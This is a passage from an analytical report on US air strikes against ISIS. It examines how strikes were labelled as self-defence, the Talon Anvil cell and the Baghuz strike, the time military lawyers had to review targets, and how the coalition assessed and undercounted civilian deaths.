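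The bigger difference is who decides. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US Army lawyers, summarises the standing rules of engagement, which date from 2005. Under these rules, unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their own troops and other US forces nearby. Senior leaders can restrict the force commanders use to accomplish a mission, for example by requiring a general's approval for certain strikes, but those restrictions do not limit unit self-defence. Troops at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent.

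Labelling a strike self-defence often matters more for how it is approved than for whether the fighter is a lawful target. Once US authorities declare a force hostile, troops may attack its members before they do anything threatening. If ISIS had that status, an officer watching an ISIS fighter could justify the same strike either as part of the mission, which required going through the campaign's approval process, or as self-defence, which did not.

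### How far the term can stretch

Under the standing rules, troops may respond to "hostile intent" as well as to an actual attack. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, including force meant to obstruct the mission, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The President or the Defense Secretary can also extend self-defence to cover partner forces. According to the handbook, the line between defending a force and carrying out its mission is not always clear.

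Each of these extensions has a good reason. A truck bomb five minutes away is dangerous before it explodes, and the United States relied on Syrian partners for most of the ground fighting. Together, though, the extensions could cover a man driving far behind the front, because he might be going to collect explosives for an attack on Syrian allies the next day. *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (The New York Times, 2021) reports that the definition could in some cases allow a strike on a car miles from friendly forces.

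Gaston (2019) wrote in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* that the law of war does not address the right to self-defence, and that few states have fully explained the standards their own forces follow. Her earlier study, Gaston (2017), describes the danger of interpreting that right broadly. In Afghanistan, troops killed civilians for coming too close to a convoy, running away from soldiers or tending irrigation ditches, which the troops took as signs of an imminent attack.

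Washington had more control over the defence of partners than over the defence of American troops. The President or the Defense Secretary has to authorise the defence of partners, so either could presumably have attached conditions, such as a maximum distance from the front line.

### Talon Anvil

Task Force 9, a classified American special operations unit, ran ground operations in Syria. Its strike cell, Talon Anvil, had about 20 people, mostly from Delta Force, the US Army's elite commando unit. They watched video from up to a dozen drones. According to a summary in The Week, the senior enlisted soldier on duty had the authority to order strikes. That soldier was usually a senior sergeant, many ranks below the brigadier generals who ran the main strike cells in Iraq.

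Dave Philipps, who investigated the cell for The New York Times with Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti, described its methods in a Fresh Air radio interview, *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. For an ordinary strike, the cell had to watch the target for a certain time, look for civilians and evidence of enemy activity, and get approval from a commander, who might have a lawyer beside him. The commander refused or told the cell to wait more often than it liked. Philipps said the cell therefore began to call the vast majority of its strikes self-defence, including some far behind the front.

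Nobody has published a count of the cell's strikes. Philipps estimated that it launched 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes in the air war. The United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles on Iraq and Syria, so his estimate would make the cell responsible for tens of thousands of them. That is hard to reconcile with the work of the Baghdad and Erbil cells unless he meant Syria alone.

The share of strikes that the task force justified as defensive is a separate figure, also about 80 per cent, which The New York Times gives for late 2018. The task force's own soldiers were usually well behind the front lines at that time, so many of these strikes must have been to defend Syrian allies, if they were defensive at all.

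People who worked with the cell objected repeatedly. Pilots refused to drop bombs when they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure telephone. Some blamed inexperience. Soldiers served in the cell for about three months at a time, and, according to an account on Fresh Air, bad strikes sometimes came in clusters after a new team arrived.

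One of Philipps's examples took place in March 2017 at Karama, a farming village on the Euphrates. Before dawn, the cell told a drone team that it wanted to use all the drone's weapons that day. The cell identified one building as an ISIS command centre, but the team saw no movement and picked up no enemy radios or phones. The team wanted to watch for a couple of hours, but the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped immediately. Afterwards the team saw women and children stumbling out, and counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. Philipps did not describe this as a self-defence strike, so the example is better evidence of the cell's impatience than of how the cell used that label.

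When he gave US Central Command the date and place of the Karama strike, it denied that the incident had happened. CIA officers had also complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. According to a former task force officer, they alleged that in about ten incidents the task force had attacked knowing that civilians would die. The officer said the inspector general found all the strikes legal, but the report remains secret.

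Stephen Renner, a professor at the US Air War College, defended the wider air campaign in *Response to the New York Times Civilian Casualty Files*, which answered another New York Times investigation. He described strikes that staff planned separately, with the smallest sufficient weapon, a lawyer's review and a senior officer's approval. His description fits the ordinary approval route much better than the one Talon Anvil's critics complained about.

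Some people told Philipps that the cell's aggression had helped to defeat ISIS in four years, and that a more cautious campaign might have left civilians under ISIS rule for eight. This is a serious argument for fast strikes in support of an advance, but it is less persuasive for striking a building in a sleeping village when the cell could have watched it until morning.

### The Baghuz strike

By March 2019, the last ISIS fighters in Syria and their families were living in a crowded camp by the Euphrates, near Baghuz. Over six weeks, 29,000 people, most of them women and children, had surrendered. Central Command and The New York Times agree on much of what happened there on 18 March, but they disagree about what the people who were bombed were doing.

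According to Central Command, hundreds of ISIS fighters attacked before dawn with rifles, grenade launchers and suicide vests. The coalition responded with so many strikes that its drones had run out of missiles by mid-morning. At about 10 a.m., Syrian allies said they were in danger of being overrun and asked for an air strike.

The task force used its one remaining drone, which was unarmed, to follow a group of fighters. A second American drone was filming the same area.

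| | Task force's drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Standard definition | High definition |
| Who was watching | The special forces officer who ordered the strike | Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar |
| What they saw | Fighters, and no civilians | Two or three men with rifles, and a crowd of women and children |

Central Command said the task force did not know the better drone was there. The staff in Qatar did not know a strike was coming, because the task force kept its operations secret even from them.

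No missiles were left, so the officer called for bombs. An F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on the crowd. Five minutes later, after ground forces saw people fleeing, it dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. An analyst typed in the operations centre's chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The attack lasted 12 minutes, and the task force logged it as self-defence.

An initial assessment put the number of dead at about 70. In November 2021, Central Command said the bombs had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It said the status of the other 60 was unclear, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. Several military lawyers told Philipps that people count as civilians unless someone positively identifies them as the enemy, a standard under which 64 of the dead were civilians.

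If Central Command's account of the battle is right, the emergency at Baghuz was real. Syrian allies under attack had asked for help, and the dispute is over whether the people in that part of the camp posed a threat. The strike still shows the danger of a short approval chain, because the staff in Qatar had the better picture and could have warned the officer if he had consulted them. The unit's secrecy kept them out as much as the self-defence label did, so a defensive strike by a less secretive unit might have gone differently.

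### The legal officer's report

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the operations centre, ordered the aircrews to preserve their video and other evidence, and reported the strike to his superiors as a possible war crime. He also passed on concerns that the task force was adding details to its strike log to justify the claim of self-defence.

Korsak's superiors did not open an investigation. A major in the Air Force's criminal investigation service told him that its agents would probably not look into the case. Korsak wrote to his command's chief legal officer in May 2019, and in August he complained to the Pentagon's inspector general.

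Investigators at the inspector general's office watched the high-definition video and called Korsak's allegation "extremely credible". One of them, Gene Tate, found two versions of the task force's casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that the strike might have violated the law of war. The copy from Central Command did not include their opinion. Tate said the office later cut every mention of Baghuz from a wider report and forced him out in October 2020. A spokesperson disputed his account and said the office had alerted Central Command soon after Korsak's complaint and notified criminal investigators in October 2020.

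### The 2022 review

After The New York Times published the story, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed General Michael Garrett, the head of US Army Forces Command, to review the case. Garrett's 20-person team examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video.

In US Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), Garrett found that the officer had acted within defensive rules authorised by the President and had not broken the law of war. The officer had confirmed a hostile act or hostile intent, and had repeatedly been told that no civilians were in the strike areas. Garrett wrote that the officer, through no fault of his own, relied on data that was "not fully accurate". Garrett applied the usual legal standard and did not judge the officer in hindsight.

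Garrett was more critical of what happened afterwards. The military had missed its deadlines for the first assessment and the later investigation, and it never closed the case, so the deaths did not appear in reports to Congress. He found no evidence that anyone had meant to hide them. In the Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022), Austin wrote that he was disappointed by the delays and by gaps in the information that reviewers had accepted. He ordered commanders to meet the deadlines. The review led to no disciplinary action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*.

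The Pentagon published only a two-page summary of the review. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* objected that readers could not tell whether Garrett's team had spoken to survivors or how it had separated civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch criticised a lack of information from witnesses, an "overly elastic definition of combatants" and the failure to make amends to the victims. CIVIC (2022) called for the full review to be released.

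*US Military Clears Itself of Blame in Syria Strike* (2022) reports that Airwars had sent Garrett evidence and asked why he had rejected the allegations. In the same article, Tate asked why nobody had acted if the military had been making the same mistakes for years. A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2022) disputed the finding of reporting delays: "We believe there was no reporting."

The summary also does not explain the second attack. Garrett called the strikes proportional, but he did not separately explain why the officer needed two 2,000-pound bombs against people running from the first explosion. This omission matters especially for a defensive strike, because the right to use force lasts only as long as the threat requires it.

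### Why requests move to the faster route

When one approval route is faster than another, officers have a reason to send requests through it. An officer who believes a target is dangerous, and who expects a long wait or a refusal, will naturally emphasise the danger and need not be dishonest to do so.

Suppose a task force carries out 100 strikes a month, and the ordinary checks cover all but the 20 made in self-defence. If officers start to label 60 of the other 80 as defensive too, the checks cover only 20 strikes, though no rule has changed. An inspector who examines those 20 may find every form complete. In Iraq in 2003, strikes on leaders skipped the Defense Secretary's review because commanders had defined the exempt targets in advance. In Syria, by contrast, the people who wanted a strike could also decide how to classify it.

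Philipps's sources describe this shift directly, and the 80 per cent figure is consistent with it. But that figure covers one unit at one time, and without a comparable figure from earlier in the war, it does not show how much the share had risen. By late 2018, Syrian allies were fighting for the last ISIS territory, so the need to defend them may really have grown. The most critical accounts come largely from people who had objected to the strikes, and most of the records that could confirm or contradict these accounts are classified.

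The best test would be to look for targets that a commander refused under the ordinary process and the cell then attacked as self-defence. Philipps's account implies that such cases existed, but neither Karama nor Baghuz is a documented example.

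## What legal advisers checked and how much time they had

In the ordinary approval process, a military lawyer normally reviewed a strike before the commander decided. American lawyers first advised systematically on air targets in the Gulf War of 1991. During the Vietnam War, they could not enter the rooms where officers chose those targets. The geographer Craig Jones traces this history in *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2021), which draws on his interviews with more than 60 lawyers, commanders and other military staff.

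### A planned target

In 1999 NATO wanted to bomb a factory at Kragujevac in Serbia that made cars on one side and tanks on the other. Industrial targets needed approval in Washington, so lawyers at the US European Command, on the Joint Staff and in the Pentagon general counsel's office all helped review them.

At European Command, the lawyer opened the file on a classified computer system. The file held images of the site, a description of its function, an analysis of what destroying it would achieve, and notes on possible harm to civilians. *International Military Operations*, from the U.S. Army's legal branch, the JAG Corps, describes lawyers examining detailed pictures of each target and its surroundings, then writing a preliminary analysis with a list of further questions.

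The lawyer had to decide whether the factory was a military objective, what advantage the attack would bring, whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attack could hit only the military part of the site. Much of the work was telling assumptions from facts. A file might assume, for example, that a building would be empty at night. At Kragujevac, people lived nearby, so reviewers rejected an early plan to use heavy bombers, and NATO attacked only the side of the factory that made tanks.

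At first, staff emailed each file from one group to the next. As the demand for targets grew, European Command's lawyers worried that they would fall behind. The command then brought all the reviewers together online almost every night, where they could settle in minutes questions that had taken days. They saved this time mainly by no longer waiting for one another's replies, so the process could get faster without shortening the review.

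A lawyer also made a final check, comparing the strikes planned for the next two days line by line with the approved list. Occasionally a target lacked approval at the right level, or planners had switched to a bomb that would do more damage than the approved one. Staff then sought quick approval, changed the bomb or cancelled the strike.

### A fleeting target

For a fleeting target, the lawyer may have only a video feed and what colleagues say about it. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a former legal adviser recalls watching three people on a large screen about four hours into a crisis. Two were on bicycles, and one looked young, "perhaps a boy". The commander asked whether he could legally kill them.

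The legal tests are the same as for the factory, but the lawyer has to apply them to people whose identity may be unknown. The lawyer must work out who they are, what makes them a lawful target, and whether the boy could be a child who has stopped to talk. The lawyer also has to consider whether the rules of engagement let this commander decide, and whether a few more minutes of watching would help or the three would ride away. In Iraq and Syria, even establishing who people were and what made them lawful targets could be hard because many armed groups fought there in fragile and shifting alliances, as the Federal Bar Association's *The Modern Battlefield* describes.

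Legal advisers usually answer aloud and give their conclusion first. Lawyers told Jones they had high confidence in the intelligence on planned targets but often saw serious gaps in the intelligence on dynamic ones. Some had been woken at night to make split-second decisions. *Almost divine power* (2021), his ISRF essay on the same research, says lawyers often work with "no real time for deliberation or second opinions".

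*Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*, a U.S. Air Force account by Kurle, gives a more reassuring picture of the air operations centre that directed aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan. The centre had four lawyers, with at least one always on the operations floor and the chief adviser, Colonel James Bitzes, on call day and night. Staff had to finish their work on an urgent target within minutes, but Bitzes denied that they "cut procedures short".

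*The war lawyers*, Jones's earlier dissertation on American and Israeli practice, found that lawyers' involvement in time-sensitive targeting was "extremely limited and sometimes non-existent". Both accounts could be accurate, because Kurle, a military press officer, was describing a well-staffed headquarters, while Jones also covered forward units that often had no lawyer. Even a headquarters lawyer could be asleep, at the gym or busy with another strike. The air operations centre in Qatar eventually moved its lawyers' quarters closer to the operations floor.

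### What the adviser cannot check

A lawyer can ask how analysts know that a building is a headquarters, but usually cannot go and look at it, question the informer or repeat the analysis. A lawyer could correctly conclude that the arms agency in Belgrade was a lawful target without discovering that the coordinates given for it were wrong, or that the two snipers at al-Jadida were lawful targets without learning of the families below them.

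Military lawyers who screened prisoners in Iraq in 2003 could test the facts better than an adviser watching three people on a screen, because they could question the prisoners. Most detainees at Camp Bucca, a detention camp in the south, arrived with little or no record of why soldiers had captured them. *Legal Lessons Learned*, a US Army study by the Center for Law and Military Operations, describes how a lawyer could ask a man about farming if he said he was a farmer.

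The adviser can still point out that a conclusion depends on one source, or ask for another drone to look at the back of the house. This helps only if the commander has time to wait and a drone to send. Lawyers also told Jones that they sometimes had to ask for extra intelligence or to join meetings they hadn't been invited to.

### Advising and stopping

Formally, the commander decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the staff lawyer as an adviser on the law, the rules of engagement and agreements with host countries. Hvylya's *The ultimate lawyer is the commander*, citing a report in The Economist, quotes a former American commander who said that a lawyer does not forbid a strike but says, "You can do that, but here are the consequences."

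A lawyer's approval is not a recommendation to attack. The Cipher Brief notes that a commander may refuse a lawful strike to avoid turning local people against the campaign, or because of personal moral doubts.

Advisers often have more influence than their formal role suggests. Commanders told them about a target and asked, "can we go ahead?", as if they could give or refuse permission. During the Kosovo war, legal advice led planners to drop some targets and to change the weapons or aimpoints for others.

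The clearest case of something like a veto was in a special operations task force in Baghdad during the war against ISIS. According to the Lieber Institute article, the lawyers, air controllers and other specialists who had to approve a strike each held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other. The commander authorised the strike once all the paddles were green. "Sometimes it took seconds," a military official who had worked there told Jones.

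This veto existed because the commander chose to wait for it. In Afghanistan, another commander's lawyer made it "crystal clear" that the commander should not attack a convoy, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander attacked anyway, and the vehicles were carrying civilians. In the 1991 Gulf War, a senior air planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting team after a personality clash. Such cases may be rare, but they give lawyers a reason to stay on good terms with the commander, and many told Jones that fitting in affected how much officers involved them.

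### The three campaigns

| | Kosovo, 1999 | Iraq, 2003 | ISIS, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where lawyers worked** | US headquarters in Europe, the Pentagon and allied capitals | Higher headquarters for planned lists, with advisers also available for urgent strikes | Strike cells and the air operations centre in Qatar |
| **Number** | One on European Command's target review group, total uncertain | No firm figure | At least one adviser in a strike cell, total uncertain |
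| **Strikes they saw** | Every fixed target, with less known about mobile ones | Planned targets, and urgent ones in a shorter review | Mostly dynamic strikes, though some made in self-defence bypassed the usual review |
| **Time available** | From one night to months | Months for many planned targets, minutes for urgent ones | Minutes, with a final decision sometimes taking seconds |
| **Power to stop a strike** | Advice only, but allied governments could refuse on legal grounds | Advice only | Advice only, but the Baghdad task force waited for its lawyers' agreement |

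European Command's lawyers had the most complete view of planned strikes. They reviewed nearly 2,000 fixed targets, about twice as many as NATO attacked. It is much less clear how often Short or his staff consulted a lawyer about the mobile targets he could approve himself.

In 2003, lawyers at higher headquarters reviewed target lists before the strikes. An official quoted in *Availability of Legal Advisers*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, supports McChrystal's account that urgent targets still received a legal review. At al-Mansur, the staff had about 33 minutes, and the lawyer would have had only part of that time.

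Quick reviews became the norm against ISIS because about 85 per cent of targets were dynamic, according to the Lieber Institute article. The whole process at al-Jadida took roughly 24 minutes. The Baghdad official's "seconds" may refer only to the final vote, because a lawyer could have been watching the video for an hour before turning the paddle. Kurle describes four lawyers, which is a useful guide to the size of such a team, but his article is undated and does not show how many there were in 2003 or during the war against ISIS.

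### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical case, three lawyers each working a twelve-hour shift would have 3 × 12 × 60 = 2,160 minutes a day between them. These figures do not describe the staffing of any of the three campaigns.

- **30 strikes a day:** 2,160 ÷ 30 = 72 minutes each
- **1,000 strikes a day:** 2,160 ÷ 1,000 = about 2 minutes each

Thirty targets a day is a realistic workload for the earlier campaigns. If European Command had reviewed all its fixed targets during the 78-day Kosovo campaign, it would have averaged about 26 a day, although it reviewed some before the war. In Iraq in 2003, aircraft flew an average of about 27 missions a day against time-sensitive and other dynamic targets. A thousand targets a day is closer to the number in campaigns that use software to help produce targets.

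The average overstates the time available at busy periods, because requests do not arrive evenly. If ten come in during one hour while two lawyers are on duty, each request gets 12 minutes of one lawyer's time. Lawyers also have to spend time attending briefings, training aircrews and explaining new rules.

In other respects the calculation exaggerates the problem. Lawyers review planned targets in advance, so on the day they may only need to check whether anything has changed. Similar targets can share much of the analysis, so a lawyer who has established that a type of rocket store is a military objective need not start again at the next one. Some strikes get no legal review, which leaves lawyers more time for the others.

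These adjustments can make a large difference. If lawyers had already reviewed 700 of the 1,000 targets and another 100 went without legal review, they would have almost 11 minutes for each of the remaining 200. The earlier reviews also took time, though other lawyers may have done them in other months, and a target that has changed since may need another full review.

### Review by category

Commanders can reduce the lawyers' workload with checklists and with standing approvals, which allow attacks on a type of target under stated conditions. Supporters argue that these settle routine questions once and leave lawyers more time for difficult cases. The U.S. Air Force JAG Corps' *The JAG in the Arena* treats good process as part of a lawyer's professional duty to be prompt and competent. Bitzes's team also gave advance training to aircrews and the controllers who direct them, so that they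 could act faster and with more confidence.

The best documented example of a checklist freeing time for hard cases comes from Camp Bucca. Lawyers asked each detainee a prepared list of questions and settled most cases quickly. They held formal hearings, usually with three lawyers on the panel, for the few detainees whose status was still in doubt. These hearings sometimes lasted four or five hours. But the questions were about the individual, and a doubtful case could wait because the detainee remained in the camp. A lawyer reviewing a fleeting target can get more time for a doubtful case only if the commander is willing to let the target escape.

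Critics object that a standing approval judges a type of target instead of the particular attack. The Kosovo files support this objection well. Bridges were an important class of target, but the nominations included two-lane wooden bridges over drainage ditches, which reviewers rejected as having no military value. "Arms factory" would also have been a poor description of the half of the Kragujevac plant that made cars. Commanders could decide in advance to attack Saddam Hussein or ISIS's oil trucks, but they could not judge in advance whether the harm to people nearby on a given day would be excessive.

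Kosovo also suggests that commanders can benefit from delegation without giving up individual review. NATO's governments delegated approval of whole classes of target, but European Command's lawyers still assessed each fixed target separately. They could do so because the targets did not move and the command had improved how it shared files. Even then, the lawyers noticed a temptation to judge a target by its collateral damage rating alone, although a low rating does not show that a target is worth bombing.

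The paddle votes in Baghdad are consistent with either view. A lawyer who turned a paddle green within seconds may have settled every important question beforehand, or may have recognised a familiar type of target and stopped thinking about it. It would help to know how often a paddle stayed red, how long the commander then waited, and whether the strikes with the fastest votes killed more civilians than the staff had expected.

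An article in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) argues that US Army leaders have too little legal training for a large war in which lawyers may be out of reach. It contrasts a chain that runs from sensor to lawyer to weapon with one that runs straight from sensor to weapon. Better training would help a commander in the second chain apply the rules, but no lawyer would be there to object that a particular target was an exception.

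## How the coalition counted civilian deaths after strikes against ISIS

When someone reported that a strike had killed civilians, the coalition carried out a credibility assessment to decide whether the report was more likely than not to be true. The coalition has confirmed 1,475 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria since 2014 this way. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, a running tally based largely on local reports, lists both that total and its own estimate of 8,264 to 13,360.

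### From a report to a ruling

The US military introduced credibility assessments around 2014 to handle large numbers of reports more quickly than full investigations could. *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes the coalition's written procedure, which had four main steps.

1. **First report.** Within 24 hours of learning of a possible incident, staff sent the basic facts to the civilian casualty cell, a team at the coalition's headquarters. The information could come from a pilot or video analyst, or from residents, journalists, aid groups or social media.
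2. **Strike match.** The cell searched for a coalition strike at that time and place. It could close the case if it found none, if the report was too vague to identify a place or date, or if only Iraqi or other partner forces had carried out a strike that fitted.
3. **Review.** An assessment officer, with a legal adviser, examined the strike logs, the typed messages between crews and controllers, and any video. Under Central Command's 2018 policy, this officer came from the command that had approved the strike.
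4. **Ruling.** A commander signed the case off as "credible" or "not credible", and could order a fuller investigation.

The assessment did not consider whether anyone was to blame.

A checklist in *CIVCAS Allegation Closure Report, Allegation No. 301* (2017), from the coalition's task force, CJTF-OIR, required an allegation to have enough detail for the cell to place the incident within a 48-hour period and half a kilometre. An allegation from a resident who knew the street could therefore fail if it was written a week later and gave no date.

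### A house in Risala

The International Committee of the Red Cross reported that an air strike had hit a house in Risala, in western Mosul, at about 4 p.m. on 18 March 2017, killing three civilians. It did not say whose aircraft was responsible. The coalition's land command, CJFLCC-OIR, assessed the Red Cross report in its *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR)* (2017).

Staff found one coalition strike in the neighbourhood that day. Iraqi troops had come under fire from a recoilless rifle, a portable anti-tank gun, and the advisers with them had asked for a strike to defend them. The advisers said in their request that nobody had seen civilians nearby. The Erbil strike cell approved the strike, and the coalition afterwards recorded five dead fighters.

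The assessor had no video from the attacking aircraft or a drone, only the coalition's own written records, and judged them insufficient to show that a coalition strike had killed the three civilians. Major General Joseph Martin, the land commander, ruled the report not credible, though staff recommended looking again if more information appeared. Censors removed the time of the strike from the released copy, so outsiders cannot check how closely it matched the Red Cross report.

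In other cases staff found no matching strike in the logs. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, describes a report of a strike on a funeral in western Mosul in January 2017. An officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But the mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, as is usual, and a video accompanying the report showed the entrance to a house. Khan found that the strike had killed 11 people.

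### Eighty-two seconds of video

Early on 6 January 2017, the coalition bombed three buildings in Zerai, another district of Mosul. It had planned the strike in advance, believing that ISIS used the site to house foreign fighters. Planners had rated the strike "low" at level 4 of the damage estimate, meaning they expected no civilian casualties. ISIS's news agency then reported that civilians might have died.

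This time CJTF-OIR staff matched the report to a strike and had an 82-second video of it, which showed no civilians. The typed messages continued for several more minutes and mentioned a wounded man, whom staff took to be an ISIS fighter, being helped from the ruins. The assessor rejected the report on the grounds that planners had concluded beforehand that there were no civilians in the buildings, and that nothing in the records showed that the strike had harmed any.

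The reasoning was partly circular, because it relied on the planners' conclusion, which the report of deaths called into question. The video was also too short to show rescuers digging people out of a collapsed house. Khan later interviewed survivors and found that the bombs had hit three family homes and killed 16 civilians.

In April 2017 the coalition announced that it had carried out no strike in the area that matched the report, although its own staff had identified such a strike weeks earlier. The New York Times sent the military coordinates, photographs and the names of the dead. The Air Force replied that the nearest strike was about 20 metres away. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020.

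### How doubt became "not credible"

There were only two possible rulings, so staff counted a report they could neither confirm nor disprove as "not credible". If the coalition received 100 reports, each with a 40 per cent chance of being true, about 40 would be true, but staff who applied the rule perfectly would reject all 100.

In practice the standard was often higher still, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress had required. The researchers interviewed more than 80 officials, military staff and aid workers, and studied a random sample of the more than 3,000 military documents they had collected, including assessments and strike data. They found that when a strike had hit a building, assessors often wanted positive proof of civilian deaths from the military's own sources,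 and treated a lack of it as a reason to reject the report.

Video is poor evidence that nobody died inside a building. In Afghanistan in 2010, assessments based on aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground later found them. At that rate, a video showing no civilian deaths should barely change an assessor's estimate. If other evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a strike killed civilians, the video should lower that only to about 57 per cent, so the report should still count as credible. The Afghan sample was small and came from another war, but cameras in Mosul also could not see through collapsed roofs.

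The problem is clearest in CJFLCC-OIR's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for CJOC-B Strike Cell Strike* (2017), which covers the strike on the suspected ISIS headquarters that went before the general's board on 14 January 2017. The United Nations had reported that a strike on a local ISIS leader that day brought down two houses and killed 19 people. Staff accepted that this was the coalition's strike, because the coalition had carried out only one in western Mosul that day. The military had watched by drone for about 45 minutes beforehand and seen no civilians, but it had recorded only the first four minutes after the attack. Staff rejected the UN's report because there was "insufficient evidence to determine whether any civilians were injured or killed".

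Reports of civilian deaths were harder to match to a strike when there had been many strikes. CJTF-OIR's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation CJTF 1521* (2018) covers a local report that coalition bombs had killed a mother and five children in Mosul's Zanjili district on 25 May 2017. The Erbil cell had approved 34 attacks that day. Staff ruled out 28 of them, mostly because they were in other neighbourhoods or aimed at roads, and examined the other six one by one. They had drone video of only two. They concluded that civilian casualties were unlikely in each of the six, and rejected the report eight months after the incident.

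Staff who judge attacks one at a time can miss a death that the coalition certainly caused. If they had known that one of the six attacks killed the family, but not which, each attack would have had a one-in-six chance of being the cause, and none would have met the "more likely than not" test.

The military could also reject its own crews' reports. On 4 February 2017 a drone crew reported that a strike in Mosul might have killed a civilian. According to CJFLCC-OIR's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR)* (2017) on that strike, the approving officer had already decided that the men around the target were ISIS fighters, but nobody had told the crew. The officer may well have been right, because staff had watched the men for hours and seen them retrieve a drone and light fires to make smoke. But the assessor relied on the judgement of the officer whose decision was in question.

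The NATO-led command in Afghanistan recognised this problem and gave the task of reviewing strikes for civilian deaths to someone outside the targeting process. Until 2019, its reviews had relied mainly on members of the unit that carried out the strike. One official told McNerney and colleagues that people who had helped to identify a target might be more inclined to believe that no civilians had died.

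The coalition sometimes reversed its rulings. In March 2017 US forces bombed a school in the Raqqa area, believing that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. They at first rejected reports of civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living there. In 2018 the coalition accepted the evidence these outside investigators had collected.

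### The ground survey

Assessments started with a report of harm, so they could not reveal deaths that nobody had reported. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal avoided this problem by starting with bomb sites. They visited nearly 150 in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017).

Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes how investigators built a sample of 103 air strikes, including some that had successfully hit ISIS. They went from house to house in three areas, compared satellite images from before and after the bombing, and excluded buildings destroyed in other ways. They also interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, and checked each reported civilian casualty with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

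One in five of the strikes in the survey had killed civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths. The coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017). The survey's rate was 31 times as high.

The sample of 103 is so small that, even if it had been random, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12 to 28 per cent, but the lower figure is still about 19 times the official rate. Some of the bombs may have been Iraqi, but Khan and Gopal found about the same rate when they counted only strikes they had identified as the coalition's, and 21 of the dead were at sites within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's logs.

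The survey may have understated the danger because it left out western Mosul, where much of the heaviest fighting took place, and the families of ISIS members, who had fled or were in camps. Gopal also thought the coalition had better informants in this region than in western Iraq. But the survey covered built-up places, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes included attacks on roads, vehicles and fighting positions. The survey is strong evidence that the official rate was far too low, but the figure of 31 may not apply to the whole campaign.

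### What the military's files contained

Through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of reported civilian casualties from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had ruled the reports credible in 216 of the 1,311. Khan found that investigators had visited the strike site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two.

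More than half of the rejected reports failed because staff found no matching strike, or found too many possible matches and too little detail to choose between them. About a quarter failed because they lacked details such as a specific location or date.

The newspaper also visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the accepted sites, reporters located the exact point of impact and found survivors and witnesses. The official death tolls were about right where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground. In the other accepted cases, the newspaper counted nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had.

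The largest discrepancy was in Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that US special operations forces bombed in July 2016. The military concluded that 7 to 24 civilians might have died among ISIS fighters. Reporters documented the names of the dead in four houses and counted more than 120 civilian deaths.

These visits were not a random sample, and the most harmful strikes may have been the easiest to trace, so the ratios cannot be applied to all 2,866 reports. But the visits suggest which mistakes the military tended to miss. The military attributed only 4 per cent of its accepted cases to mistaking civilians for fighters, while reporters found that this was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents they visited. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the casualties. A unit that makes this mistake is likely to record the dead as enemies killed, so the mistake will not appear in its own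 records.

Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, replied that investigators might be unable to reach sites or interview people in hostile territory. This reasonably explains why they did not visit areas while ISIS held them, but it is a weaker explanation for places that Iraqi or Syrian allies had since recaptured and reporters could reach.

McNerney and colleagues found that the strike records were unreliable too. McNerney told Army Times (2022) that researchers had called the data management "a hot mess". Staff sometimes typed entries by hand, and some members of the casualty cell could not open the classified network that held the official damage assessments. After the military replaced its video storage system, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database.

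The RAND study and Khan's investigation are not entirely independent, because Larry Lewis, who had called for checking casualty estimates against real data, co-wrote the study and was one of Khan's sources. But the site visits and the military's files provide separate evidence of many of the same failings.

### Why the totals differ

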